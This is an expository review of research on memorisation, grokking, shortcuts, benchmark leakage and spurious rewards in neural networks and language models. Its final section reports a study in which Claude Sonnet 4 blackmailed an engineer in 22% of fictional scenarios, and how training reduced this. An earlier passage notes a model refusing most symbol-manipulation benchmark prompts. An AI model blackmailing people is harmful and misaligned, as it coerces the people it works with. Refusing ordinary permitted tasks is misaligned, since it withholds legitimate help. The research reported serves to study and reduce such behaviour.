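Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, explain the late transition by comparing two circuits, or parts of the network that can each produce the answer. One memorises and the other applies the general rule. The memorising circuit develops faster, but the general one is more efficient, meaning it can produce equally confident answers with smaller weights. Once the network fits the training data, weight decay gradually shifts it from the memorising circuit to the general one.

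The size of the dataset matters because every additional example makes memorising more expensive, whereas the cost of the rule stays the same. As a simplified calculation, suppose memorising one example adds k to the sum of squared weights, and the rule costs K in total. For n examples, the rule is cheaper if

$$n > \frac{K}{k}$$

Below this critical size, weight decay favours memorisation and there is no reason to expect a late transition.

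Varma and colleagues used this theory to predict two further effects and then observed both. When a network that had learned the rule continued training on a dataset well below the critical size, its test accuracy collapsed. Near the critical size, some networks improved late but only to partial accuracy. The first effect shows that a network can abandon a general rule it has learned if memorising becomes more efficient. It does not show whether a shortcut can displace the relevant feature in the same way.

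Efficiency is one of several explanations for grokking. Others are that the network forms structured representations, or that the kind of solution gradient descent favours changes during training.

### Memorising and generalising at the same time

Lee and No (2026), in *Slower Generalization, Faster Memorization*, found that memorisation and generalisation can overlap, although grokking can give the impression that memorisation has to finish first. They trained small transformers to compare two five-letter DNA strings by filling in a 6-by-6 table of scores. A fixed rule determines each entry from its neighbours and the letters being compared. They counted an answer as correct only if the whole table was right.

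To track memorisation separately, they added four random bits to the answer for each training example. These bits could not be predicted from the scoring rule, so the network had to memorise them. With small datasets, the network learned the tables and the random bits at about the same speed and did badly on new examples. With larger datasets, it learned the tables first, even though the tables were much longer than the random bits.

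Early in training, the network's accuracy on the training tables roughly equalled the sum of its accuracy on the random bits and on new tables. This suggests that it got some training examples right by memorising them and others by applying the part of the rule it had learned. The sum does not divide the examples exactly between these two groups, because the relation held only early on and the random bits were a different task from the tables.

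When the dataset was just large enough for the networks to begin generalising, adding examples let them fit the training set in fewer updates, presumably because a partial rule left less to memorise. Beyond a certain size, more data slowed both fitting and generalisation. This slowdown did not appear when So and colleagues trained similar networks to multiply three-digit numbers.

They investigated the slowdown with simpler rules that update a row of cells, each 0 or 1. Under one of these, Rule 90, a cell becomes 1 if its two neighbours differ. Neither neighbour alone predicts the result, but in a limited sample one of them will correlate with it slightly by chance. Such correlations are typically around 3% with 1,000 independent examples and 0.3% with 100,000. When the researchers added these correlations to the training data, the networks generalised sooner, even though the test data had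 none. When they removed the single-input correlations, the networks took longer to fit the data.

A misleading cue can therefore help a network learn the relevant rule. Similarly, Chou and Hoang's two-layer networks succeeded on unbalanced data, where the shortcut may have helped them learn which numbers were odd. In both cases, the cue involved inputs that the full rule also uses.

### When to expect a late transition with a shortcut

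In modular addition, the general rule competes with memorising the whole training set. With a shortcut available, it competes with using the shortcut and memorising only the exceptions, which is much cheaper. The calculation for grokking extends to this case. Let S be the cost of the shortcut, q the share of examples it gets wrong, and r the share that the relevant feature gets wrong. If q is larger than r, the solution based on the relevant feature is cheaper when

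$$n > \frac{K-S}{k\,(q-r)}$$

Suppose K is 1,000, S is 50 and k is 1, and the relevant feature is always right. Without a shortcut, the critical size is 1,000 examples.

| Share of exceptions to the shortcut | Critical number of training examples |
|---|---|
| 10% | 9,500 |
| 5% | 19,000 |
| 1% | 95,000 |
| None | No finite number |

These figures are invented, and the weight-decay penalties for features and memorised examples may not simply add together in a deep network. But they show why grokking without a shortcut is a poor guide to what happens when one is available. If the shortcut has no exceptions, or fails less often than the relevant feature, more data and longer training do not make weight decay favour the relevant feature.

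A late transition is most plausible when there are many exceptions, the relevant rule is simple and reliable, and training continues long after the network fits the data. Weight decay must also be strong enough to matter but weak enough that the network still fits the exceptions. If it is too strong, the network may do better using the shortcut and getting the exceptions wrong. That could be why, under stronger weight decay, many of Chou and Hoang's networks reached perfect test accuracy and then returned to near-shortcut performance.

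A network can also learn the relevant feature late even when it has no memorisation to overcome, as in LaBonte and Muthukumar's XOR simulations. Those networks encoded the shortcut and the relevant feature in separate neurons, so a network that learns the relevant feature late may still keep the shortcut.

A network trained from scratch on Waterbirds is unlikely to switch to the relevant feature late in training, because recognising birds is difficult and the network can instead memorise just 240 images. Pretraining makes the relevant feature much easier to use, but Izmailov and colleagues found that the length of training had little effect on how well a retrained last layer performed. At the training lengths they tried, there was no sign that the relevant feature emerged late in the representation.

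## When memorisation helps generalisation and when it harms it

Memorising a training example can make a network more accurate on new ones. Feldman argues that when many kinds of example are rare, a training procedure must memorise to reach the best achievable accuracy.

### Rare subtypes

A class contains many subtypes. Photographs of birds, for instance, differ in species, viewpoint and setting. A few subtypes are common and many are rare, a pattern known as a long tail. The training procedure is not given these frequencies in advance, and the model often cannot label a subtype reliably until it has been trained on an example of it.

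A training set of n examples will then contain many singletons, each the only example of its subtype. Nothing else in the data supports a singleton's label, so a network can fit it only by memorising it. Labelling the subtype correctly lowers the error on new examples by about 1/n if the subtype makes up about 1/n of all data, and by almost nothing if it is far rarer. It is impossible to tell from one example how common its subtype is, so a training procedure that avoids memorising singletons also misses the ones that would have lowered the error.

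In an example from Feldman, with n set to 1,000, half of the data comes from 500 subtypes that each have a frequency of one in 1,000, and the other half comes from 500,000 subtypes that each have a frequency of one in a million. There are two possible labels, and one subtype's label gives no information about another's.

| Frequency of each subtype | Number of subtypes | Expected singletons | Fall in error from correcting one |
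|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 500 | 184 | 0.1 points |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 500,000 | 500 | 0.0001 points |

Only 27% of the 684 singletons are worth memorising. A procedure that memorises everything and guesses on subtypes it has not seen has an error of about 34%. If it guesses on the singletons too, its error rises to about 43%. If the subtype frequencies were known, ignoring the 500 rarest singletons would raise the error by at most 0.05 percentage points. Memorising them is necessary only because they look the same as the other singletons.

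Feldman's general result is

$$\text{error} \ \ge\ \text{lowest achievable error} + \tau_1 \cdot \mathbb{E}[\text{singletons fitted wrongly}], \qquad \tau_1 = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\alpha^2(1-\alpha)^{n-1}]}{\mathbb{E}[\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}]}$$

where α is the frequency of a randomly chosen subtype. The quantity τ₁ is the expected frequency of a subtype that has appeared exactly once, which is about 0.27/n in the example. Feldman also calculates it for a Zipf distribution, in which the i-th most common subtype has a frequency proportional to 1/i. With 50,000 subtypes and 50,000 examples, τ₁ is about 0.47/n and 17% of the examples are singletons. In a task with ten classes, failing to fit them costs about 7 points of accuracy, when the lowest achievable error is about 15%.

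Not memorising singletons adds almost no generalisation error if no subtypes have frequencies near 1/n, however many singletons there are. Wrong labels also reduce the added error. Feldman multiplies it by the difference between the probability that the observed label is right and the probability of the most likely alternative. With two classes and 10% wrong labels, that factor is 0.8, so memorising still helps. It stops helping when the observed label is no longer the most likely one. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) describes a later proof that singletons must be memorised, but states that it is unclear how far such results extend to typical datasets.

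The argument also assumes what Feldman calls coupling, which means that fitting an example changes the model's answers on other members of its subtype. Without coupling, one could correct a model's answers on the training images alone, and its accuracy on new images would stay the same. Nearest-neighbour methods have this coupling, and so do linear classifiers in many dimensions if the subtypes are different enough. Feldman expects deep networks to have it too.

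### Removing memorised examples

Feldman and Zhang tested the argument by retraining networks without the examples that had high leave-one-out scores. On ImageNet, removing the roughly 32% of training images that scored 0.3 or more lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 points, compared with about 2.6 points for removing the same number at random. The difference is modest, but the memorised images include mislabelled ones, which probably have no effect on accuracy or reduce it.

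The theory also predicts that a useful memorised image will help with a few test images that resemble it. To check this, Feldman and Zhang estimated the influence of each training image on each test image. They calculated influence like the memorisation score, but counted correct answers on the test image instead of the training image.

They looked for pairs of training and test images from the same class in which the training image had a memorisation score of at least 0.25 and an influence of at least 0.15 on the test image.

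| Dataset | Pairs | Test images in these pairs | Share of test set | Test images influenced by only one training image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 35 | 33 | 0.33% | 31 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1,015 | 888 | 8.88% | 774 |
| ImageNet | 1,641 | 1,462 | 2.92% | 1,298 |

They then retrained on CIFAR-100 without the training images in these pairs, at most 1,015 of 50,000. Test accuracy fell from 76.06% to 73.52%. On the 888 influenced test images it fell from 72.14% to 45.38%, which accounts for 2.38 of the 2.54 points lost. Networks trained on a random 70% of the data reached 72.3%, so removing 15,000 random images lowered accuracy by only about 1.2 points more than removing the images in these pairs.

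Part of this benefit comes from how the dataset was assembled. Pairs with an influence above 0.4 were almost always near-duplicates or photographs from the same series. They made up less than a fifth of the pairs. The images in the other pairs looked very similar but mostly came from different series.

Of the 18,099 CIFAR-100 images that scored above 0.25, at most 1,015 appear in a pair, so most memorised images had no visible benefit. But the test set is too small to show every benefit. A subtype with a frequency of one in 50,000 has an 18% chance of appearing among 10,000 test images. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that the benefit can also extend beyond close matches, because memorising rare examples can help a model with new combinations of their features.

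### Fitting noise with little harm

A network that interpolates also fits labels that are wrong. The theory of benign overfitting explains how it can still predict well. In *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019) studied the minimum-norm solution when there are more dimensions than examples, so a linear model can match every noisy target exactly.

Suppose there are 1,000 examples. Ten directions in the input have a variance of 1 and determine the target, apart from noise with variance σ². Another 100,000 directions have a variance of 0.0001 each and are irrelevant. As with the noise vectors in Sagawa and colleagues' model, the irrelevant parts of any two examples are nearly perpendicular, so a model can use them to fit each example's noise separately. On a new input, the stored noise mostly cancels, leaving a variance of about σ² × 1,000/100,000, or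 1% of the noise variance. Estimating the ten important directions from noisy data adds about another 1%.

The general result uses the variances λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … of the input along its main directions, and two measures of how many directions remain after the first k. If S_k is the total variance along those remaining directions, the measures are

$$r_k = \frac{S_k}{\lambda_{k+1}}, \qquad R_k = \frac{S_k^2}{\lambda_{k+1}^2+\lambda_{k+2}^2+\cdots}$$

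In the example, both equal 100,000 for k = 10. Let k\* be the smallest k for which r_k is at least a constant times n. The noise then adds an error of

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{k^*}{n} + \frac{n}{R_{k^*}}\right)$$

up to constant factors. Overfitting is benign if k\*/n, n/R_{k\*} and r₀/n all approach zero. In words, few directions are important, the unimportant ones far outnumber the examples, and the total variance is small compared with the number of examples. The last condition stops the model from using the unimportant directions to fit the rule as well as the noise.

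These conditions are hard to carry over to deep networks. Bartlett and colleagues assume that the input is a linear transformation of independent components, an assumption that fails even for the neural tangent kernel approximation. *The Implicit Bias of Benign Overfitting* (2022) shows that benign overfitting generally does not occur in linear regression when the true relationship is not linear. According to *Benign Overfitting and the Geometry of the Ridge Regression Solution* (2025), the theory is far less developed for classification, even with linear models.

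"Benign" means only that the memorisation does no harm. Feldman and Zhang point out that methods that do not interpolate predict just as well under the same conditions, so this theory gives no reason to memorise. The theory also covers only new inputs from the training distribution. In the example, if the irrelevant directions had 100 times their usual variance in new data, the error from stored noise would rise from 1% of the noise variance to 100%.

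### When an exact fit rules out ignoring the shortcut

Wald and colleagues prove a counterpart for data with a shortcut. Their training data comes from two environments, such as two hospitals, and each input has the form

$$x = y\,(\mu_c + \theta\,\mu_s) + \text{noise}$$

Here μ_c is the relevant feature and μ_s is the shortcut. They point in random, perpendicular directions. The shortcut's strength θ is 1 in the first environment and a different value, θ₂, in the second. A classifier's robust error is its highest error for any θ between −1 and 1, so a classifier must nearly ignore the shortcut to have a low robust error.

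The theorem applies when the numbers of examples N₁ and N₂ are both above 65, the required margin γ is at most 1/(4√N), and θ₂ is greater than −N₁γ/√(288N₂). Here N is the total number of examples, and the margin is relative to the typical size of an input. Wald and colleagues prove that, for some feature strengths, noise level and number of dimensions, a learning rule can fit the training data, but any rule that fits it with margin γ has a robust error of at least 50%. On the same data, a rule that does not have to fit every example can reach an arbitrarily low robust error. Each of these statements holds with a probability of at least 99%.

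To see why, let θ₂ be 0.5. With so many dimensions, the only way to find the features is to add up the training inputs, each multiplied by its label and a weight. Most of an example's margin comes from its own noise, so the classifier can fit the data only if nearly every weight is positive. But every input also contains some of the shortcut, which positive weights cannot cancel.

Wald and colleagues' alternative first averages the inputs, multiplied by their labels, within each environment, which gives roughly μ_c + μ_s and μ_c + 0.5μ_s. It then uses held-out data to combine the two averages so that positive examples have the same average score in both environments. Subtracting half of the first average from the second removes the shortcut and leaves 0.5μ_c. This gives the examples from the first environment negative weights, so the classifier no longer fits many of them. A classifier that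 used μ_c alone would fit all the training data, but no procedure can reliably distinguish it from the other classifiers that do.

The theorem is strongest when one environment has few examples. If N₂ is at most N₁²γ²/288, the theorem covers every value of θ₂, and the shortcut only has to be about as strong as the relevant feature. For balanced data or smaller margins, the relevant feature may have to be much weaker than the shortcut. The theorem therefore shows that such data exists, but it doesn't show that every exact fit relies on a shortcut.

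| | Benign overfitting | Wald and colleagues' theorem |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rule | Minimum-norm linear regression | Any linear classification rule that fits the data with a margin |
| Dimensions | Unimportant directions far outnumber examples | Dimensions far outnumber examples |
| Features | Linear relationship, small total variance | Relevant feature weak enough compared with the shortcut |
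| New data | Same distribution as the training data | Any strength of the shortcut, including reversed |
| Result | Error close to the lowest possible | Error of at least 50% in the worst case |

A single classifier can satisfy both descriptions. Wald and colleagues deliberately ran their simulations in the range where overfitting is benign, with 800 examples from one environment and 100 from the other. Five methods designed to reduce shortcut use, including group DRO, beat ERM when there were few dimensions. As the dimensions increased, these methods began to fit all the training data and their advantage faded, while the two-stage rule stayed robust.

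On Waterbirds, Wald and colleagues added a penalty for missing more waterbirds on one background than on the other. The penalty worked for small models but stopped working at around 1,000 features, where the model began to interpolate. The two-stage version reduced the gap between backgrounds by an average of 20% at every model size.

### Three outcomes in one regression task

Bayat and colleagues show how the amount of example-specific detail can make harmless memorisation harmful. In their task, the target is a function of one relevant number plus random error, and the input contains that number and a set of random numbers with standard deviation σ_ε. They trained three models until the loss fell below one millionth.

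| σ_ε | Their name for the outcome | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | Good | The rule, with narrow spikes at the training points that match the errors in their targets |
| 0.001 | Bad | Part of the rule, with the random numbers used to fit the rest |
| 0 | Ugly | A wildly bending curve through every noisy target |

In the third case, the model has no way to identify individual examples, so it can fit the errors only by distorting the rule. (The paper calls the models linear, but a linear function of one number could not fit the errors this way.) The label "good" overstates the first outcome, since a model that learned the rule and ignored the errors would predict at least as well.

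Minimum-norm linear regression gives a rough idea of where the first outcome turns into the second. Let the relevant number have a variance of 1, and let s be the total variance of the random numbers. If there are enough of them for the examples' noise vectors to be nearly perpendicular, the weight on the relevant number is about

$$\frac{n}{n+s}$$

times its true value. With 1,000 examples, the model learns 99% of the rule if s is 10, 50% if s is 1,000 and 9% if s is 10,000. More examples help because one weight on the relevant number serves all of them, whereas each example needs its own correction through the noise.

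### Penalising memorisation directly

Becker and colleagues tested whether less memorisation leads to better generalisation on real images. They measured memorisation with their random-label output layer, or head, which predicted the labels from the network's final representation. Only this head learned from the random labels, so the measurement did not affect the rest of the network. In a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, the head predicted about 70% of the random labels correctly, choosing from 100,000 possible labels.

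They then added a penalty that trained the earlier layers to make the head fail. On ImageNet, this raised test accuracy by 1.5 points to 68.5%. When they reshuffled the random labels on every pass, so that no network could learn them, the gain disappeared. On CIFAR-100, the penalty also suppressed memorisation, but training accuracy stayed the same and test accuracy fell. This happened with both a convolutional network and a transformer, so the dataset seems to matter more than the architecture.

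Becker and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from undersampling. If a class has many examples, a network that cannot use the details of individual images has to use features common to the whole class. If there are few, those examples may share features only by chance, and a new image may resemble one memorised image more than the class as a whole. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class and ImageNet has about 1,280.

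Three further experiments support this explanation. On subsets of ImageNet, the penalty helped only when the subset contained a large fraction of the data, even though networks memorised more on the smaller subsets. The penalty improved accuracy substantially when wrong labels were added to ImageNet, where memorising them could only do harm. On ImageNet-LT, where some classes have very few training images, networks trained with the penalty failed to learn classes with fewer than 80 images. Suppressing memorisation could not do this kind of damage in Bayat and colleagues' regression task, because one rule covers all the data and there are no rare subtypes to learn.

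The ImageNet gain may not have come from less memorisation overall. The penalty on the final layer moved some memorisation into earlier layers, and when Becker and colleagues penalised all the layers, memorisation fell throughout but test accuracy did not improve. Near-duplicates of training images in the test set explain part of the CIFAR-100 result, since the penalty did less harm on a version of the dataset without them.

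The head also measures something different from the leave-one-out score, and the correlation between the two on CIFAR-100 was only 0.08. A network can represent an ordinary image of a cow in enough detail to attach a random label to it, even if it would have classified that image correctly without training on it.

### Fitting a cow on sand

In the example of cows on grass and camels on sand, an image of a cow on sand has a high memorisation score if networks otherwise rely on the background, regardless of which features they use to fit the image. Whether fitting it helps or harms generalisation depends on those features.

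| What the network uses to fit the image | Other cows on sand | Camels on sand |
|---|---|---|
| Details of that photograph | No change | No change |
| Sand as weaker evidence for "camel" | More accurate | Less accurate |
| The cow's shape | More accurate | No change, or more accurate |

In the first case, memorising the image has only hidden the shortcut's failure on it. In the last, the network has learned something from the image about cows on sand, as Feldman's coupling requires. Usynin and colleagues similarly distinguish an example's influence on itself from its greatest influence on any test example. Rare examples tend to have high self-influence, but only some of them improve predictions on other images.

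The effect of memorisation also depends on whether the other training images could have taught the network the same thing. In Feldman's model, nothing else in the data indicates a singleton's label, so memorising it does not replace learning a better rule. By contrast, when the exception is a cow on sand, the many cows on grass show what a cow looks like. If memorising the exception removes the pressure to use that information, as in the lost-pressure argument, it causes harm that Feldman's model does not include.

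Feldman notes that subtypes need not match human categories, because they depend on how the learning algorithm represents its inputs. If a network represents mostly backgrounds, a cow on sand belongs to a rare subtype far from other cows, whereas it is an ordinary cow if the network represents animals. Relying on the background as a shortcut can therefore make some examples rare, so that memorising them looks necessary.

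This may explain why limiting memorisation helps some small groups and harms others. In CelebA, a network can learn about blond hair from 22,880 images of blond women, and Nanfack and Belilovsky improved accuracy on the worst-performing group by switching off the units meant for memorised details. The smallest classes in ImageNet-LT have no larger group from which a network could learn their features, and networks trained with Becker and colleagues' penalty failed to learn those classes. Feldman and Zhang warn that any technique that limits memorisation, including model compression, will harm under-represented groups the most.

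The Waterbirds scores that Bayat and colleagues report measure only self-influence, so they cannot show whether memorising a waterbird on land helps with other waterbirds on land. But TRAK, the method used to compute those scores, also estimates how much each training image influences every other one, so it could be used to answer that question.

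## Memorised answers and shortcuts in language models

A network trained on Waterbirds goes through the same 4,795 images repeatedly, so it has many chances to memorise the exceptions. A language model, by contrast, is first pretrained to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in trillions of tokens of text, most of which appears only once or a few times. Fine-tuning then adapts the model with a much smaller set of examples, sometimes repeated dozens of times. The model can interpolate a small fine-tuning set, though it usually cannot fit all of its pretraining text.

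### How much a language model can store

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured capacity through compression in *How much do language models memorize?* A model that has memorised a text gives it a high probability, so anyone who has the model can encode the text in fewer bits. Morris and colleagues count the bits saved beyond what general knowledge of the language would save. To rule out general knowledge, they trained small models on sequences of 64 tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token carries 11 bits, so each sequence carries 704, and a model can save bits on a particular sequence only by memorising it.

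As the datasets grew, the amount stored levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter (weight). A model with 6.86 million parameters stored about 25 million bits, the content of roughly 36,000 sequences. This is a lower bound on capacity, because training may not find the weights that store the most.

Estimates of how much a model can memorise per parameter vary with the set-up. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate of about 2 bits per parameter for invented facts. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) ran a similar test with random labels and found about 0.78 bits per parameter. For adapters, the small sets of extra weights that people often use for fine-tuning, *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measured at least 2 bits per adapter parameter on one model.

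Even at the highest of these figures, a model's capacity is tiny next to a pretraining dataset. In an example from Morris and colleagues, a model has 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could store about 29 billion bits, or 0.002 bits per token. When they trained models on real text, memorisation rose until the data exceeded the model's capacity, then fell as the model began to generalise. They call this turning point grokking, although here it depends on the amount of data rather than on long training. With enough text and no duplicates, models completed passages from the training set no more often than passages they had never seen, so verbatim reproduction does not by itself prove memorisation.

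An average of 0.002 bits per token is still enough to store some texts in full. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) studied passages that the Pythia models can continue word for word for 32 tokens. Some were frequent, occurring more than five times in the training data, and the rest were rare. In the model with 1 billion parameters, the loss on both kinds fell below that of comparable text within the first 1% of training. Simulated updates on other text hardly affected the rare passages but tended to undo what the model had learned about the frequent ones, which may be why those needed repetition.

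### Logic puzzles with one statement changed

A model may solve a familiar problem by recalling the answer or by using a procedure that also works on new problems. Researchers can distinguish the two by changing the problem so that the recalled answer is wrong.

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, tested for memorisation with knights-and-knaves puzzles. Knights always tell the truth, knaves always lie, and the task is to work out from the characters' statements who is which. A program generated the puzzles, then replaced one statement, or part of one, so that the solution changed. Other variants changed only the names or the wording.

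The researchers fine-tuned Llama3-8B and GPT-4o-mini on 1,000 puzzles for each number of characters from three to eight, and on 200 puzzles with two. GPT-4o-mini reached nearly 100% training accuracy on the easier sets. They then scored memorisation as

$$\frac{\text{puzzles solved} - \text{puzzles solved both before and after the change}}{\text{all puzzles}}$$

If a model solves 90 of 100 puzzles and still solves 45 of those after the change, the score is 0.45. On training puzzles with eight characters, scores were around 0.5. Changes to the logic generally reduced performance more than changes to the language did.

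This score needs only one trained model, unlike the leave-one-out score, but it counts every inconsistency as memorisation. When the researchers redefined knights as liars, accuracy fell almost to zero, and the score for Llama3-8B rose to about 0.8. They suggest that the model associated knights with honesty, which would be a shortcut from pretraining rather than a memory of particular puzzles. The comparison with new puzzles is better evidence of memorisation, because models generally solved more of the training puzzles than of the new ones, but a larger share of their solutions to the training puzzles failed when the puzzle was changed.

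Memorising did not stop the models from learning a general procedure. Fine-tuning on puzzles of one size usually improved accuracy on other sizes. The memorisation score rose as training went on, but of the training puzzles they solved, the models could still solve a growing share after the puzzles were changed. Small transformers likewise memorised and generalised at the same time when comparing DNA strings. But the puzzles in this experiment had no shortcut that worked for most examples, so they do not test whether memorising exceptions lets a model keep relying on a shortcut.

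Tests published in 2026 found smaller effects in the strongest models. *GTBench* (2026) modified problems in graph theory and gave them to five models. Overall accuracy fell from 60.0% to 56.7%, which could easily be due to chance. GPT-5 solved every modified problem. Claude Sonnet 4.6's results changed on five problems, and four of those changes were improvements. The other three models (Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Large and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite) failed the modified versions of some problems they had originally solved and showed no improvements, which may mean that they relied partly on familiar templates. With only 18 comparisons per model, the test could have missed a moderate effect.

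*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) altered the text of problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, in 13 ways. Accuracy fell by an average of 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but by 47% and 53% for the open-weight models Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking and Nemotron-7B. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52%, mainly because it refused most of the prompts that involved manipulating symbols. The changes scrambled the presentation of the problems, so a model could fail because it could not decode the text, whether or not it had memorised the original. All the models did fairly well when only words were substituted, which is evidence against heavy reliance on exact wording.

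### Benchmarks in the training data

Popular test questions often appear online with their solutions and can enter pretraining data. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, checked for this by giving models the first part of a question and asking them to continue it. Given "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B reproduced the rest of a question about powers of 2 and then answered it correctly. The table shows how often two models, given the first 60% of a question, reproduced the rest exactly.

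| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| MinervaMath | 0.4% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0% | 0% |

The Qwen model also correctly answered 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 questions, compared with 2.4% for Llama. The two AIME rows are useful to compare because the questions come from the same competition but the 2025 ones are newer. When test questions leak into the training data, the test score partly measures training accuracy. The model might still have solved many of the leaked questions without having seen them.

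### Rewarding wrong answers

Leakage may explain an odd result from reinforcement learning. A model trained this way on mathematics usually writes several solutions to each problem, a program rewards those with the correct final answer, and training makes the rewarded solutions more likely. Shao and colleagues reported in 2025 that Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved even when the rewards were random or went to wrong answers. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, reports that random rewards raised the model's MATH-500 accuracy by 21.4 percentage points, while correct rewards raised it by 29.1.

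In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) proposed that training with incorrect rewards activates answers the model had already memorised. They tracked perplexity, which is higher when a model assigns a text lower probability. As training continued, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's perplexity fell on the MATH-500 answers but rose on the full text of questions and answers. In Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-2-7B, both measures rose.

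Yan and colleagues looked for the change by copying internal activity from the retrained model into the original, one layer at a time, and checking whether the original then gave the retrained model's correct answers. Copying the feed-forward blocks, which process each token separately, worked better than copying the attention heads, which move information between tokens. The effect stayed strong up to layer 20 of 28, then dropped sharply. In one example, a feed-forward block at layer 19 produced an early signal and another at layer 23 added the answer, "4". In a run that ended in the wrong answer, later blocks still pushed towards "4", but the signal at layer 19 was weaker. They concluded that layers 18 to 20 trigger retrieval and that the layers after them adapt to it.

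They tested this by restoring the original feed-forward weights in some layers of the retrained model. The table gives accuracy on the questions they classed as leaked.

| Model | MATH-500 | MinervaMath |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 78% | 50% |
| Retrained | 98% | 88% |
| Retrained, layers 18–20 restored | 86% | 72% |
| Retrained, layers 21–22 restored | 92% | 78% |

Restoring the original weights in layers 18–20 removed 12 of the 20 points gained on MATH-500 and 16 of the 38 gained on MinervaMath. Accuracy hardly changed on questions the model had answered correctly all along. These layers therefore account for some of the gains, but not all. Keeping the retrained weights only in layers 18–22 gave 46% accuracy on MinervaMath, below the original model's 50%.

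The way Yan and colleagues classified questions as leaked is a weak point. They counted a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before the training and right afterwards, which would include questions that the training helped with for other reasons. This definition is also hard to reconcile with the original model's 78% on those questions. Yan and colleagues also treat MinervaMath as contaminated, although Wu and colleagues found almost no sign that Qwen had memorised its text.

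A more selective test supports a smaller role for memory. Yan and colleagues trained a detector on activity at layer 19 and dampened 50 neurons in that layer only when the detector flagged a leaked question. The retrained model then missed 19 of the 128 MATH-500 questions that it had got right only after retraining. The detector flagged none of the 130 questions from two newer benchmarks, so accuracy on those questions stayed the same.

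The pattern does not hold across model families. Llama and OLMo-2 showed neither the gains nor the internal changes. Qwen3-8B improved and showed signs of leakage, but copying its activity did not produce the same peak in the middle layers. The clearest replication came from a smaller Qwen2.5 model, where restoring layers 18–20 cut accuracy on 38 leaked questions from 39.5% to 2.6%.

### Is leakage the whole explanation?

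Wu and colleagues trained the same Qwen model on newly generated arithmetic problems. Correct rewards steadily improved its performance, random rewards gave no reliable improvement, and rewards for wrong answers quickly ruined it. They concluded that the earlier gains came from leaked answers. But they also found that the standard chat format had lowered the model's initial MATH-500 score, and that much of the apparent gain only brought the score back to its level without that format.

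Random rewards favour right and wrong answers equally, so it is not obvious why they should strengthen a memorised answer. Wu and colleagues point to clipping, a rule that limits how far one update can change a token's probability. With a limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 0.5 can rise only to 0.6. A token at 0.85 could rise to 1.02, but no probability can exceed 1, so the limit never restricts its increase. Random updates would then tend to strengthen tokens that were already likely, including memorised answers. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Exploration vs Exploitation* that clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens in this model and that accuracy often improved with clipping switched off. These results make clipping an unlikely cause, but they do not rule out that the model retrieves memorised answers in some other way.

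Chen and colleagues instead attribute the gains from random rewards to the strength of the model. A model that is usually right produces few wrong answers for random rewards to reinforce. In their experiments, random rewards also helped a strong version of Llama but not a weaker Qwen model. This comparison doesn't rule out leakage, because the Llama model's base and teacher models both showed signs of having been trained on MATH-500.

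Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Probe with Participation Trophies* by using newly generated word problems. They applied random rewards to versions of OLMo-2 saved at different stages of its training. One version, which started at 13.5%, gained an average of 26.8 points, mostly because four of its eight runs ended between 59.0% and 77.5%. Stored answers cannot explain this gain. But the effect was erratic. Across twelve versions from the later stage of training, the average change ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points, and only three versions gained more than 10 points.

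In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem. Accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. Without the instruction, it never exceeded 23%. Random rewards can therefore bring out a skill or a way of answering that the model already has. When Qwen2.5 answers leaked questions, retrieving memorised answers probably also raises accuracy, but how much of the original gain this explains is unknown.

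### Training on cases like the test

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports the same kind of gap in a model's behaviour rather than its mathematics. The researchers, at the AI company Anthropic, used fictional scenarios in which the company's model Claude could reach a goal by unethical means, such as blackmailing an engineer. Claude Sonnet 4 did so in 22% of cases.

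The researchers first fine-tuned the model on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the AI behaved well, which lowered its rate of misbehaviour only to 15%. When the responses in the training data also discussed the ethical reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much data it fell to about 1%. But training on scenarios like the test did not reduce misbehaviour in a separate automated audit that covered a wider range of situations.

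A different dataset generalised better. In it, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives advice, explaining its reasoning in line with Anthropic's written principles for Claude. Training on 3 million tokens of this data matched the result from 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios and gave the best overall result on the audit. Without a final step that rewrote the responses to fit the principles more closely, the rate on the original test was 19%. The explanations therefore seem to matter, but the change of situation may matter too, since the test-like scenarios also contained ethical reasoning and did not generalise in the same way.

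These results show narrow generalisation but do not establish that memorisation caused it. The model behaved better in test scenarios that were not in its training data, so it had learned something that applied to new cases of the same kind. It might have learned to recognise that kind of scenario, which would be a shortcut, but the experiments did not identify the feature it used. They also did not measure how much training on any single example affected the model's behaviour on that example.

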